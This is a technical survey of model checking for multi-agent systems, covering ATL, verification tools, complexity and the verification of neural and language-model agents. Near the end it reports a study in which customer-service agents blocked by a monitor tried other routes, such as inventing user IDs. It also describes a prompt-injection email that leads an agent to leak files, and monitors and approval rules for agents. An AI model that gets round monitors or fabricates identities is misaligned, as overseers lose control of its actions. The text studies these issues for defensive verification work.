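Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin (2024), in *As Soon as Possible but Rationally*, study agents that want to reach a target at the lowest cost. With Nash equilibria and non-negative costs, checking a program is again coNP-complete. Non-cooperative synthesis is NP-complete against one rational agent but EXPTIME-hard against two or more, and they left open whether it is decidable in general. They also treat the environment as a group that agrees on trade-offs, so its rational responses are the Pareto-optimal ones.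 *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences* (2026) allows much richer preferences, described by automata that compare runs. Cooperative synthesis is then PSPACE-complete, while non-cooperative synthesis is undecidable even with two players.

### When to keep the worst case

Brice contrasts a hospital lift with a self-driving car. The lift should reach every requested floor, even if a child keeps pressing the button for the first floor. Failure could be serious, and a good design can meet the requirement whatever people do, so the engineer should insist on the worst-case check. The same check is too strict for the car, because if all other drivers might conspire to kill the passenger, the safest strategy is to leave the car in the garage.

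The worst-case check is also better when the engineer doesn't know the other agents' goals, or when one of those agents may be an attacker. It often takes less computation too, since ATL model checking takes polynomial time in the size of the game.

Many systems need both checks, each for a different requirement. At the crossing, the engineer can require a's program to avoid a crash against every possible b, and to get a across against every b that wants to pass. The waiting program does both. If b's driver falls asleep, b no longer acts on the goal the engineer assumed, and a is delayed but does not crash.

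## Running the check and reading the verdict

Twenty vehicles at one junction, each waiting, passed or crashed, have 3²⁰ combinations of local states, about 3.5 billion. Suppose a vehicle that goes alone passes, vehicles that go in the same step crash, and the rest keep their current state. Then the only unreachable combinations are the roughly 10 million with exactly one crashed vehicle, so building only the reachable states barely reduces the total. The reachable states have about 1.1 trillion transitions, because each waiting vehicle doubles the number of joint actions.

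The algorithm for ATL examines each transition once for every operator in the formula. At a million transitions per second, checking a single operator for the twenty vehicles would take twelve days, even though their ISPL program is only a few hundred lines long. A short program can describe a system with a very large number of states. This problem is called state explosion, and much of the work on model checking since the 1980s has tried to avoid it.

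### Cost by the state and cost by the program

Researchers usually measure the running time of a check against the number of states and transitions in the model. By that measure, ATL model checking takes polynomial time when every agent can see the full state. But users give the tool a program, which may describe a model exponentially larger than itself. In 2006, van der Hoek, Lomuscio and Wooldridge found that ATL model checking is EXPTIME-complete when its complexity is measured against the length of such a program.

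He and colleagues made the same comparison in October 2026 for agents that see only part of the system and have no memory. Their compact descriptions use Boolean formulas for the initial states, protocols and transitions. Programs for MCMAS and similar tools translate naturally into this form.

| Logic | Kind of ability | Cost on listed states | Cost on a compact description |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATL with "next" only | objective | P | PSPACE |
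| ATL with "next" only | subjective | between NP and Δ₂ᴾ | P^NEXP |
| ATL | either | Δ₂ᴾ | P^NEXP |
| ATL\* | either | PSPACE | P^NEXP |
| Strategy Logic with knowledge | set by the formula | PSPACE | AEXP(poly) |

Problems in P can be solved in polynomial time, and problems in PSPACE can be solved with polynomial memory. A problem is in NEXP if a program can verify a correct guess, which may be exponentially long, in exponential time. Δ₂ᴾ covers problems that can be solved in polynomial time with the help of a solver for NP problems, and P^NEXP is the same with a solver for NEXP problems. AEXP(poly) covers problems that can be solved in exponential time with a polynomial number of switches between "there is" and "for all".

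The guess here is a uniform strategy. An agent that sees thirty yes-or-no variables has about a billion local states, so a strategy for it is a table with about a billion rows. The case in the first row of the table above doesn't require guessing such a large strategy, because an objective ability to achieve something in the next step depends only on the present action, and any legal action is part of some uniform strategy. A subjective ability has to work from every state the coalition considers possible, and that set can be exponentially large even when the program is short.

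Huang, Chen and Su reported in 2015 that checking ATL and ATL\* with objective ability is NEXP-complete on compact descriptions. But He and colleagues found that both halves of the proof fail. The argument that the problem is at least that hard used a formula about a single step, which can be checked with only polynomial memory. The argument that it is no harder used a computation that switches repeatedly between "there is" and "for all", which NEXP does not allow. The corrected class is at least as large as NEXP. It suits formulas that contain other strategic formulas, since a checker can solve one NEXP problem, negate the answer and use it in the next.

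Model checking ATL\* is harder than model checking ATL when the states are listed explicitly, but the two problems are in the same complexity class when the system is described compactly. He et al. suggest that the difference on listed states may help explain why MCMAS supports only ATL, and that the shared class on compact descriptions might justify extending it to ATL\*. Whether their result carries over to ISPL is an open question.

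### Ways to avoid listing every state

These are worst cases, and most real systems are far more regular. A binary decision diagram exploits this regularity by storing a set of states as a chart of yes-or-no questions in which identical parts appear only once. In the vehicle example, each of the twenty vehicles has two variables, one for "crashed" and one for "passed". To recognise a reachable combination, the diagram tests the vehicles in turn, recording only whether none, one or several have crashed so far and checking that no vehicle has both crashed and passed. Five nodes per vehicle are enough for this, so about a hundred nodes represent all 3.5 billion states.

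The size of the diagram depends heavily on the order of its variables. If all twenty "crashed" variables come first, the diagram must record exactly which vehicles crashed until it reaches the "passed" variables, which takes about a million nodes. Finding a good order is hard, so tools such as MCMAS reorder the variables while they run.

A checker can search backwards without expanding the diagrams. For the backward step Pre(C, T), *ATL\*AS* starts from the transitions that lead outside T. Dropping the next state from these transitions leaves the pairs of a state and a coalition move that could lead outside T. The result is the set of states in which the coalition has a move that is not in any such pair.

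Bounded model checking looks only at runs of up to k steps. It writes the question as one large formula of ordinary logic,

Init(g₀) ∧ T(g₀, g₁) ∧ … ∧ T(gₖ₋₁, gₖ) ∧ (bad(g₀) ∨ … ∨ bad(gₖ)),

where Init describes the initial states, T the transitions and bad the states that break the requirement. A solver for such formulas then looks for values that make it true, and these values spell out a run. With twenty vehicles, the solver finds a crash at k = 1. But only one vehicle can pass safely in each step, so a run on which all twenty get across first appears at k = 20. A search up to k = 19 finds none, which is no proof that none exists.

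Partial-order reduction suits agents that do not share a clock. Suppose each of the twenty drivers switches on their headlights before reaching the junction, in any order. There are over a million (2²⁰) sets of cars that could have their lights on, but if nothing depends on the order, the checker can follow a single order through 21 states. The method does not help at the crossing, where all the vehicles move in every step. It also fails for requirements that mention the next step, because skipping an order changes what comes next.

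Abstraction merges states whose differences don't affect the requirement. For "no crash ever happens", it does not matter which vehicles have passed, so the model can record only how many vehicles are waiting, have passed or have crashed. This reduces 3.5 billion states to 211 reachable ones. For a requirement about vehicle a, the engineer tracks that vehicle separately and counts the other nineteen by status, which gives 572 states.

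These abstractions lose nothing because the vehicles are interchangeable. Rougher abstractions usually add behaviour. If no run of the merged model reaches a crash, no run of the original does either, but a counterexample may contain a sequence of steps that is impossible in the original. Checking an ability takes more care because, in the merged model, the opponents must have at least their original moves and the coalition must have at most its original moves.

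An engineer may also want an answer for any number of vehicles. Take the requirement that once b has passed, a can force its own passage:

AG(passedB → ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F passedA).

This is true with two vehicles and full sight, because no vehicle is left to block a. With three it is false, because the third vehicle can wait as long as a waits and go when a goes. Adding more vehicles doesn't change the verdict, since one uncooperative vehicle is enough to block a. Three is therefore a cutoff for this requirement, a number of agents beyond which the verdict stays the same. Parameterised verification aims to find and prove such cutoffs. No algorithm can do this for every system, but experimental versions of MCMAS do it for certain classes. Without such a proof, the verdict from checking a small instance applies only to that instance.

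### Choosing a tool

The tools differ most in what they assume agents see and remember, and that is the first thing to match to the problem.

| Tool | Model | Requirements | Sight and memory | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCMAS | interpreted systems in ISPL | CTL, knowledge, ATL | local states, no memory; uniform strategies only on request | open source; version 1.2.2 dates from March 2015 |
| MCMAS-SLK | interpreted systems | Strategy Logic with knowledge | partial sight, no memory | experimental extension |
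| MCMAS-SL[1G] | interpreted systems | Strategy Logic with one goal at a time | full sight, memory | experimental extension |
| STV | asynchronous agents | ATL, also with probabilities | partial or full sight, no memory | researchers extended it in 2025 |
| VITAMIN | several, as separate modules | several, including ATL and natural strategies | depends on the module | prototype in 2024, in use in 2026 |
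| ATL\*AS | a subset of ISPL | ATL\* on finite or infinite runs | full sight, memory | new in 2025, code online |
| EVE | reactive modules with LTL goals | LTL on some or all Nash equilibria | full sight, memory | published in 2020, code online |
| PRISM-games | games with chance | ATL with probabilities and rewards | full sight, memory where needed | first described in 2013 |

For the crossing, MCMAS is the natural choice for checking what a vehicle knows, and either MCMAS or STV for checking what a vehicle without a camera can force. EVE can check whether every equilibrium is safe, and PRISM-games suits models in which brakes fail with a known probability. None of these tools handles partial sight with unlimited memory in general, because that problem is undecidable.

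Ferrando and Malvone, who develop a competing tool called VITAMIN, complain that MCMAS is hard to extend with new logics or models, that its graphical interface needs the Eclipse programming environment, and that its documentation is thin. They find STV similarly inflexible. They gave no benchmarks for VITAMIN, arguing that it could include any rival's method as a module. In 2024 their public repository contained only the architecture, and users could run the modules through a website but not read their code.

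### Letting a language model propose the strategy

Natural strategies, the short lists of rules that a person could follow, are expensive to find because existing tools try every list up to the allowed complexity. Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, give a bound on the number of lists that grows with the square of the complexity in the exponent. With five symbols for conditions and two actions, it is about 16 million for a complexity of 3 and 2.4 trillion for 4. Checking any one list is comparatively cheap, so they let a language model do the guessing:

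1. The language model receives the game, the coalition, its goal and the limit on complexity.
2. It proposes an ordered list of rules for each agent in the coalition.
3. VITAMIN checks that the rules are legal and within the limit, and that they achieve the goal whatever the other agents do.
4. If they fail although ordinary ATL shows that some strategy exists, the language model gets an explanation of the failure and one more try.

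A bad guess wastes time but cannot produce a false guarantee, because the program accepts only strategies that VITAMIN has verified.

For testing, five experts built a set of games by hand, and the team varied these to get 4,211. Variants of the same game were never divided between the development and evaluation sets. On 1,411 games, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B reached the right outcome in 92% of cases. In 41 of the others it proposed a strategy that VITAMIN rejected, and in 72 it found none although one existed under ordinary ATL. Some of those 72 may not be mistakes, because the only winning strategies could exceed the complexity limit. However, the score leaves out 51 further games in which the output exceeded its length limit. Counting these as failures lowers the score to about 89%.

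The running times are harder to compare. NatSTV, which searches exhaustively, took 0.8 seconds on a game with 6 states and about 313 seconds on one with 12, and it timed out at 14. The new method took about 70 seconds with 6 states and 200 with 50. However, the 50-state game allowed strategies with a complexity of up to 100, while NatSTV's largest game allowed only 10. A higher limit gives an exhaustive search many more strategies to check, but it only makes more of the language model's answers acceptable. An exhaustive search can also establish that no short strategy exists. If the language model finds none, the new method can establish this only when the ordinary ATL check shows that no strategy exists at all.

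### How far the tools get

In November 2025, *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* applied STV to Perun, a rocket that the Polish company SpaceForest built to carry experiments to the edge of space. The rocket can keep its engine running or shut it down. The team built models from test flights and simulations, with time steps from 1 second down to 0.1 seconds, and stopped any check that reached four hours.

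One requirement was that the rocket can finish its flight close to the planned path. Without probabilities, STV confirmed this in about a tenth of a second on the largest model, which had 11,210 states. Checking whether the rocket could do so with a probability of at least 0.25 took 4.5 seconds with 1,102 states and 17 minutes with 5,602, and timed out with 11,210. When the rocket had only rounded sensor readings, the 5,602-state check took 30 minutes.

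A month earlier, *ATL\*AS* had compared two ways of representing states, decision diagrams and explicit lists, on a simple counter with finite runs. The version with lists took over 27 hours for nearly 500,000 states, while the version with diagrams handled more than 3 million in under an hour and a half. Longer formulas were a bigger obstacle, because no available program could build the automaton for a formula that listed 19 events in sequence, and both versions failed with only about 1,000 states.

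No other tool had been made for full ATL\*, so *ATL\*AS* used MCMAS-SL[1G] for comparison. The task was to check that each of several processes sharing a resource can always ensure that its wait ends.

| Processes | States | MCMAS-SL[1G], seconds | ATL\*AS, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 21 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 49 | 234 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 113 | 4,339 | 6.9 |
| 6 | 257 | 60,851 | 21 |

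The older tool took 17 hours on 257 states. Both problems have the same worst-case complexity, and the newer tool is faster mainly because it uses smaller automata and solves parity games more quickly.

ATL\*AS also checked a computer network in which two defenders protect five servers from an attacker. It finished in under an hour on models with more than a million states, and found that the defenders need a budget of between 10 and 14 units, depending on how they judge suspicious activity. Real defenders cannot see everything the attacker does, but the tool assumes they can, so the model represents partial sight by limiting the defenders' actions according to how suspicious each server looks. The budgets are exact for that model but only approximate what defenders with partial sight would need.

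The main comparison of tools for equilibria is from 2020, when Gutierrez and colleagues tested EVE against MCMAS and PRALINE, another tool that computes Nash equilibria, with a two-hour time limit. In one example, servers exchange updates in pairs, and each extra server doubles the number of states and triples the number of transitions. EVE could determine whether an equilibrium exists for up to eight servers, PRALINE for up to seven and MCMAS for up to four. With three servers, MCMAS was the fastest. EVE's developers chose the examples, and MCMAS solves a slightly different problem from the other two tools because it is limited to strategies without memory.

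The figures for MCMAS are now mainly of historical interest. In 2015 its developers reported that it handled models of business services with up to 10¹² states without difficulty, and that their version of the muddy children puzzle ran well with up to 100 children. On a card game, MCMAS managed 14 cards and timed out after 24 hours with 16, while NuSMV ran out of memory at 12. The number of states alone is a poor guide to whether a check will finish. The 2015 models were very regular and most of the formulas were about time and knowledge, so the gap between 10¹² states and the 257 above does not show that tools have got worse.

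### What comes back

When AG ¬crash fails, the checker prints a run that ends in a crash. The engineer should replay it against the real system first, since the run may expose a mistake in the model instead of a fault in the design.

When a ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ formula is true, some tools also return a strategy that makes it true. One MCMAS example uses an old Chinese story in which the general Tian Ji races three horses against the king's. Each of the king's horses is faster than the general's horse of the same class, and the king will run them from fastest to slowest. MCMAS finds the order that wins two of the three races, in which the general runs his slowest horse against the king's fastest. An engineer can verify such a strategy separately by writing it into the agent's protocol and checking the result with plain CTL.

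A false ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ formula is harder to explain because no single run refutes it, and the other agents may have no strategy that prevents the goal. At the crossing, b has no strategy that keeps a from passing, even though a cannot force its own passage. A tool can instead show b's reply to each of a's moves: b goes if a goes and waits if a waits.

A timeout gives no information about whether the requirement holds. An "unknown" result gives slightly more, because STV can return it when its upper and lower bounds disagree, which rules out the easy cases where the bounds agree and settle the answer. After either result, the engineer can shrink the model, simplify the formula or allow more time, but should not count it as a pass.

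### Verdicts that are easy to misread

By default, MCMAS lets an agent choose different actions in global states that look the same to it. Suppose the vehicles have no cameras and the engineer checks whether they can both get across, ⟨⟨a, b⟩⟩F(passedA ∧ passedB). MCMAS returns "true", because it lets b wait in s0 and go in s1. With the option -uniform, it returns "false". ATL\*AS accepts much of the same input language but assumes that agents see the whole global state, so it would also return "true". All three results are correct, but they apply to different kinds of agent.

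Equilibrium tools can give different results for a similar reason. Gutierrez and colleagues ran EVE, PRALINE and MCMAS on the pair of bisimilar three-player games in which merging two states removes the equilibrium. EVE finds an equilibrium in both games, but the other two tools do not, because they use the usual definition of a strategy.

MCMAS reports a formula as true only if it holds in every initial state, so it can report both a formula and its negation as false. In the model of the dining cryptographers, which has 32 initial states, "cryptographer 1 is paying" and "cryptographer 1 is not paying" are both false.

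Requirements of the form "if p, then q" are true whenever p never happens. In the program without cameras, MCMAS confirms

AG(K(a, passedB) → ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F passedA),

which seems to mean that a can use what it learns about b. But a never learns that b has passed, and the formula would be just as true with "a crashes" after the arrow. Checking EF K(a, passedB) exposes the problem at once.

The rocket study has a requirement of this kind, that the rocket can ensure it is on course whenever its engine is off:

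⟨⟨Rocket⟩⟩G(Disengaged → GoodState).

A rocket that never shuts down its engine satisfies this requirement wherever it flies. That may be why STV found the requirement true in every model without probabilities. In the models with probabilities, the requirement fails at a threshold of 0.9, so the rocket apparently cannot always avoid a shutdown in those models. Adding F Disengaged inside the same ⟨⟨Rocket⟩⟩ would exclude strategies that never shut down the engine, but the formula would then need ATL\*.

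The same requirement shows how much a verdict can depend on the model. With full sight and a threshold of 0.5, STV gave these answers:

| Time step | States | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 1,102 | true |
| 0.5 s | 2,209 | false |
| 0.2 s | 5,602 | true |
| 0.1 s | 11,210 | false |

The runs used the same rocket, flight data and formula, and differed only in the time step. An engineer who had run only the 0.2-second model would have reported that the requirement holds. Each verdict is correct for its own model, but the verdicts were still changing at the finest time step, so none of them is good evidence about the rocket.

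## Modelling agents built on neural networks and language models

At the crossing, the engineer wrote each vehicle's rule for choosing actions. Many agents now learn their rules through a training program that adjusts the numbers in a neural network until the agent performs well. The finished network is still an exact mathematical function, so an engineer can put it into a model as a protocol, but only very small networks are easy to check. Agents built on language models, which are very large networks that read and write text, raise further problems because their actions can include any text and nobody knows exactly what their goals are.

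### A network as a protocol

A recurrent network is a network with memory. It keeps a list of numbers called its hidden state, h, and updates it at every step. When the simplest kind receives an observation xₜ, it computes

hₜ = σ(Wₓxₜ + W_h hₜ₋₁ + b) and yₜ = W_y hₜ + c.

Training sets the matrices Wₓ, W_h and W_y and the vectors b and c, while σ is a fixed nonlinear function. The output yₜ contains a score for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest score.

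These parts fit the definition of an interpreted system. The agent's local state is its hidden state together with its current observation, its protocol allows only the highest-scoring action, and the equation for hₜ is part of its local transition function. Even if vehicle b observes only its own status, a recurrent network can count steps in its hidden state, so training could produce the plan in which b waits one step and then goes.

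Such a protocol is also a strategy, so once networks control both vehicles, any remaining choices belong to the environment. LTL can then express whether the vehicles ever crash, because this is a property of runs. To check whether vehicle a *could* have avoided a crash, the engineer has to restore to the model the moves that a's network never makes.

In a stochastic game, the network can output a probability for each action instead of a score. If networks control all the agents, no choices remain and the model's behaviour is purely probabilistic. If a network controls only agent a, agent b still has choices, and the engineer can analyse how b might exploit a's policy.

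The main difficulty is the number of local states. A hidden state of four 32-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3 × 10³⁸. A checker cannot list them all, so it must either reason about whole regions of values or sample individual ones.

### Verifying small networks

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) analyses sets of states in systems where each agent has its own observations and memory, and the environment is nondeterministic and only partly visible. To refute a requirement, the method looks for a lasso, a run that returns to an earlier state and then repeats forever. To prove that nothing bad ever happens, it looks for an invariant, a set of states that contains the initial states and that no step leaves. If the set contains no crash states, the system never crashes. The method covers networks with and without memory, and LTL requirements with and without a time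 limit.

Sampling is faster but gives weaker results. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, estimate how often a network would choose a forbidden action in a given situation:

1. During training, they record which hidden states occur in which situations.
2. They train a second network, a classifier, to recognise hidden states that could occur in a given situation.
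3. They draw random hidden states and discard those that the classifier rejects.
4. They count how many of the rest lead to a forbidden action.

The classifier matters because most random hidden states could never arise. Without it, the estimate for the smallest task was 24% instead of 1.4%. The experiments used robots that navigate a grid without hitting obstacles and pairs of robots that push a box together. The margins below are in percentage points, at 99% confidence.

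| Task | Units | Exact method | Sampling method |
|---|---|---|---|
| navigation, 4 × 4 grid | 4 | 1.44% in 223 s | 1.42% ± 1.0 in 0.03 s |
| navigation, 8 × 8 grid | 8 | 13.01% in 1,051 s | 13.37% ± 1.05 in 0.02 s |
| navigation, 16 × 16 grid | 12 | no result in 45 minutes | 0.79% ± 2.61 in 0.02 s |
| two robots, 10 × 10 grid | 16 | not applicable | 1.18% ± 1.76 in 0.02 s |
| two robots, 20 × 20 grid | 32 | not applicable | 1.73% ± 2.12 in 0.05 s |

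In the last three rows, the margin is larger than the estimate, so the true figure could be zero or more than twice the estimate. More samples would reduce the margin, but slowly. To keep the sampling error below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the method needs ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) samples. With δ = 0.0005, that is about 10,400 samples for an error of 2 percentage points and about 4 trillion for an error of one in a million. The percentages are also shares of the possible hidden states that lead to a violation, and a robot in use may reach some of those states often and others almost never.

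For a team, Marzari and Marchesini check each network separately and report the worst result. This works for their requirement that each robot push when it is in front of the box, but it would not work for "the vehicles never both go", because going is a mistake for vehicle a only if vehicle b goes too.

### Plans as Kripke structures

A language-model agent consists of a language model and the ordinary software around it. The software gives the model text, called the context. The model generates more text, which may include a request to run a tool, such as a program that sends emails. The software adds the tool's result to the context, and the cycle repeats.

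One way to verify such an agent is to check its plan before it acts. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in these agents. In one of them, *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), a language model translates a plan from English into a Kripke structure and an LTL formula, and a model checker tests whether the structure satisfies the formula. On a simplified version of PlanBench, a collection of planning problems, GPT-5 scored 96.3% on F1, a measure that falls with both missed errors and false alarms. But according to the review, nobody has verified that the Kripke structures had the same meaning as the plans.

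A translation can be grammatical and still wrong. Suppose the requirement is that vehicle a goes only after b has passed, which in LTL is

G(goA → passedB).

A language model might instead write G(passedB → F goA), which means that whenever b has passed, a goes at some point. If both vehicles go at the first step and crash, b never passes, so this formula is true and the checker reports no problem.

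Dantas and colleagues cite a test of this kind of error in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. Of the problems GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% were grammatical but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best model with special training got the meaning right in 34.2%. Current models probably do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but a checker cannot determine from the formula alone whether it expresses what the engineer meant.

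Plan length is another limit. Dantas and colleagues found that verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. A fixed list of 30 actions is easy to check because it is a single path. But if each action can succeed or fail and the plan must cover every case, there are 2³⁰ (about a billion) possible runs.

Agents are much easier to verify when they follow a workflow that a developer has drawn in advance as a graph. AgentProof, a tool in the survey, can check graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. Of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% broke a rule about when a human must approve an action. But most agents choose each step as they run, so there is no such graph to check beforehand.

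### The language model as an unpredictable component

An engineer can also model only the software around the language model and let the language model make any choice that the software permits. *AgentVerify* (Fang, 2026) represents an agent this way, as a finite-state machine. Its states record, for example, that the agent has called a tool or is waiting for a human. The machine in the experiments has about 120 states.

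Fang provides 23 LTL templates for requirements on memory, tools, requests to external services and dealings with humans. One requires that a human approve every high-risk tool call just before it happens. The engineer can check this without predicting the language model's output. If the requirement holds for every possible output, it holds for the real model too, provided that the state machine describes the software correctly. However, requirements about success usually fail. For example, "The agent eventually finishes its task" is false because an unpredictable component may do nothing useful forever, just as the vehicles may wait forever at the crossing.

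Fang's experiments test something weaker than this. They run an agent built on GPT-4-turbo, record what it does and check the recording against the templates. Each recording covers only one run, so finding no violation in it does not show that other runs are safe. In 15 scenarios with a deliberate violation, the check on complete recordings missed 2 violations. A simpler method that tests conditions before and after each action missed 3, so the experiments give little evidence that temporal logic helped. A version that checks the agent while it runs missed 14, because the violations were spread over more steps than it could track.

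The templates also show how hard it is to write a good requirement. One of them is

¬F(delete ∧ F email),

which forbids the agent to send any email after deleting anything. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to delete a temporary file and email a summary to a manager. Fang describes the violation as doing this without human approval in between, but the formula does not mention approval. It would also reject a run in which a human approved both steps. Another template forbids deceptive answers. To use it, somebody must first decide which answers are deceptive, and the state machine offers no way to do so.

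### Probabilities learned from behaviour

An engineer can estimate how likely each choice is instead of allowing every choice. *AgentGuard* (2025) uses an agent's observed inputs and outputs to build a Markov decision process, a model in which a single decision-maker acts and chance determines the result. It updates this model while the agent runs and uses a probabilistic model checker to estimate the risk of failure. The estimates depend on the conditions under which the agent ran, so they may no longer apply if another agent changes its strategy.

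*AgentGuard* needs probabilities for whole sequences of events, and errors in such sequences may be related. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that doesn't assume these errors are independent. Suppose two checks must both fail before an agent can leak a file, and each fails 10% of the time. The risk of a leak is 1% if the failures are independent, but 10% if the checks always fail together. Unless the engineer specifies how the failures are related, the monitor uses the higher figure and blocks the action if that figure exceeds a set threshold. This caution makes sense when several agents use the same language model, since they may all make the same mistake.

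### Agents that share memory

Language-model agents that work together often read and change the same data, and a reply can take seconds or minutes to generate. In an example from *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026), a flight agent reads that a trip is on 14 June and starts to write a booking request. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent. The flight agent then books the wrong date, 14 June, even though no component has failed.

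Khan's model contains a set of agents, a shared memory and a list of available tools. Each operation has three phases, in which an agent reads some data, generates its reply and writes the result. The model keeps a log of who read and wrote what. Khan uses it to define four kinds of error:

- An agent acts on data that has changed since it read them, as in the flight example.
- An agent chooses a tool that is no longer available.
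- An agent builds on another agent's work, which that agent then withdraws.
- Tools take effect in the wrong order.

The model checker TLC found an example of each with only two agents, at most two memory cells and at most four operations. Small models are enough to show that an error is possible, because one bad run proves it. To show that the errors can also be prevented, Khan wrote detectors and control programs and proved them correct with Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. The proofs consist of 274 obligations.

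Some of the control programs also ran with real language models. In one experiment, a supervising agent sometimes withdrew a plan that others had already started to use. Depending on the language model, this happened in 0%, 15.5% or 44.5% of sessions. The verified program prevented the resulting error in all 120 affected sessions, whereas the error occurred every time without it. Other tests measured protection against stale data. On one workload, a method that checks for changes before it accepts a result used about 8% more tokens (the units of text that language models process) than no protection. Locking the data while an agent works used up to 2.3 times as many tokens as no protection.

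Khan assumes that an agent's output depends only on what it read. A real language model's output usually also depends on chance. A single run therefore can't show whether old data caused a wrong booking, because the agent might have made the same booking with the new data.

### What these models leave out

Most of these models are monolithic, including the two in the survey that deal with several agents, neither of which uses ATL or a game. One is *AgentVerify*, which Dantas and colleagues classify as multi-agent. The other is used to check how a language model divides tasks among factory robots, and it combines all the robots into a single automaton.

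| Work | Model | Separate agents? | What it cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* | a Kripke structure for one plan | no | what anyone could do instead |
| Fang | one state machine | no | what a user or attacker can force |
| *AgentGuard* | one learned decision process | no | how other agents would respond to a change |
| Khan | agents, shared memory and tools | yes | what an agent can force or wants |
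| *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* | networks with their own memories | yes | what an agent could do with another strategy |

Security shows why this matters. Suppose an agent reads a company's email and can send files, but only after a user approves. An attacker can email the agent and include instructions that it may follow. In a monolithic model, EF leak is true, because a file leaks if the user approves the wrong request. That formula does not distinguish this case from one in which the attacker needs no help from the user. In a model with separate agents, the engineer can check

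¬⟨⟨attacker, model⟩⟩F leak.

Under this requirement, the attacker cannot force a leak even if the language model does everything the attacker wants. The requirement holds if the software waits for the user's approval and the user can always refuse. It is cautious because it doesn't rely on the language model to recognise an attack.

### What the engineer would need to know

To build such a model, the engineer has to describe each agent's local state, protocol, moves and goals. The engineer can find out much more about some of these than about others.

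A language model agent's local state is its context, since the model's reply depends only on the context, fixed settings and chance. An engineer who runs the agent can record its context exactly, but usually cannot see the context of another company's agent. There are also too many possible contexts to list. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a context of only 1,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible values. The engineer must therefore merge contexts, as Fang does.

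Merging contexts is safe when checking that a requirement holds on all runs, if the model allows every action that the agent could take in any of the merged contexts. It is not safe when checking whether an attacker can achieve something, because a uniform strategy cannot treat merged contexts differently, while a real attacker may be able to tell them apart. The checker could then report that an attack is impossible when it isn't.

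Dantas and colleagues suggest that checking ATL for language-model agents is undecidable because the agents do not see each other's reasoning, but the undecidability result also requires agents that remember everything they have seen. A language model's context has a maximum length, so an agent without unlimited storage elsewhere has only finitely many local states. Checking ATL for such agents is decidable in principle, but there are too many possible contexts for an exact check to be feasible.

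The protocol is the easiest part to know, because the software around the language model determines which tools it may call. If the software refuses every payment above €100, that limit holds however the model behaves. Very general tools weaken such guarantees, since an agent that can run its own programs may be able to delete files even if the engineer gave it no deletion tool.

Moves are harder to model, because the engineer must also know what each action does and how the other agents can respond. Language-model agents are good at finding moves that nobody planned for. In one study that Dantas and colleagues discuss, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions by customer-service agents, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one route, they tried others, such as inventing user IDs. The study used two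 fairly small models and nobody has replicated its figures, but it is a reason to include false identities and false messages among an agent's moves. At the crossing, for example, if b's agent sends the message "I have passed", a knows only that b sent it, unless the model makes false messages impossible.

Goals are the least certain part of modelling these agents. An engineer can read an agent's instructions but cannot confirm that the agent pursues them and nothing else. An agent may also interpret its goal correctly and still choose poor actions. Rational verification assumes that agents pursue known goals well, so applying it to these agents requires experimental evidence that they do.

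### How rational are language models?

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested two language models in negotiations and auctions. In their sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you, whatever the others do. Suppose it is worth 100 to you. If you bid 90, you save nothing when you win, but you lose the item to anyone who bids 95. If you bid 110 and the next-highest bid is 105, you win but pay 5 more than the item is worth to you.

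This is an easy test of rationality, since a bidder does not have to predict what anyone else will do. One model bid its exact value in all 30 trials, while the other did so in only 3.3% of them, though its bids were usually close. Rationality in this sense therefore depends on the particular language model, and an engineer who replaces the model needs new evidence. Even 30 successes in 30 trials are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%.

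The less exact model may still be rational enough for many purposes, because with both models the item always went to the bidder who valued it most. A check that assumes perfect play would be wrong about the less exact model, but one that allows for small mistakes, such as a check on ε-equilibria, might describe it well. Negotiations are a harder test, and Albayaydh and Zhao cite 2024 research in which language models often accepted offers that were worse for them than an available alternative. When they tried to study how three agents divide goods fairly, only 4.2% of trials produced usable results.

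They also built a program that checks whether each message between agents follows the rules of the negotiation before delivering it, and can repair the message if it doesn't. With fixed rules for making and answering offers, both models always reached an agreement, compared with about 97% and 93% of the time in free conversation. Adding the checks made the outcomes less variable. Like Fang's recordings, these checks apply only to the current run and don't prove what an agent could force in other runs.

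Albayaydh and Zhao remark that, to their knowledge, nobody has connected the formal verification of multi-agent systems with language-model agents to check whether negotiations follow their rules. The gap seems to extend beyond negotiation, since neither of the multi-agent studies in the survey by Dantas and colleagues uses ATL. However, when Dantas and colleagues repeated their search in September 2026, they found ten relevant studies they had missed and one from late June that appeared after their first search. The June study translates English into formulas about strategies, which helps engineers write requirements. Language models that propose strategies similarly help engineers find winning plans. In both cases, the language model assists with the verification and is not the agent under test.

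### Cheaper proofs

Proofs about single programs have become much cheaper. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem used the language model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, with an average of about 1.5 million lines of proof per library. The proofs concern the compiled code, which is the form a computer runs. Smith notes that formal verification used to be too expensive for almost everyone.

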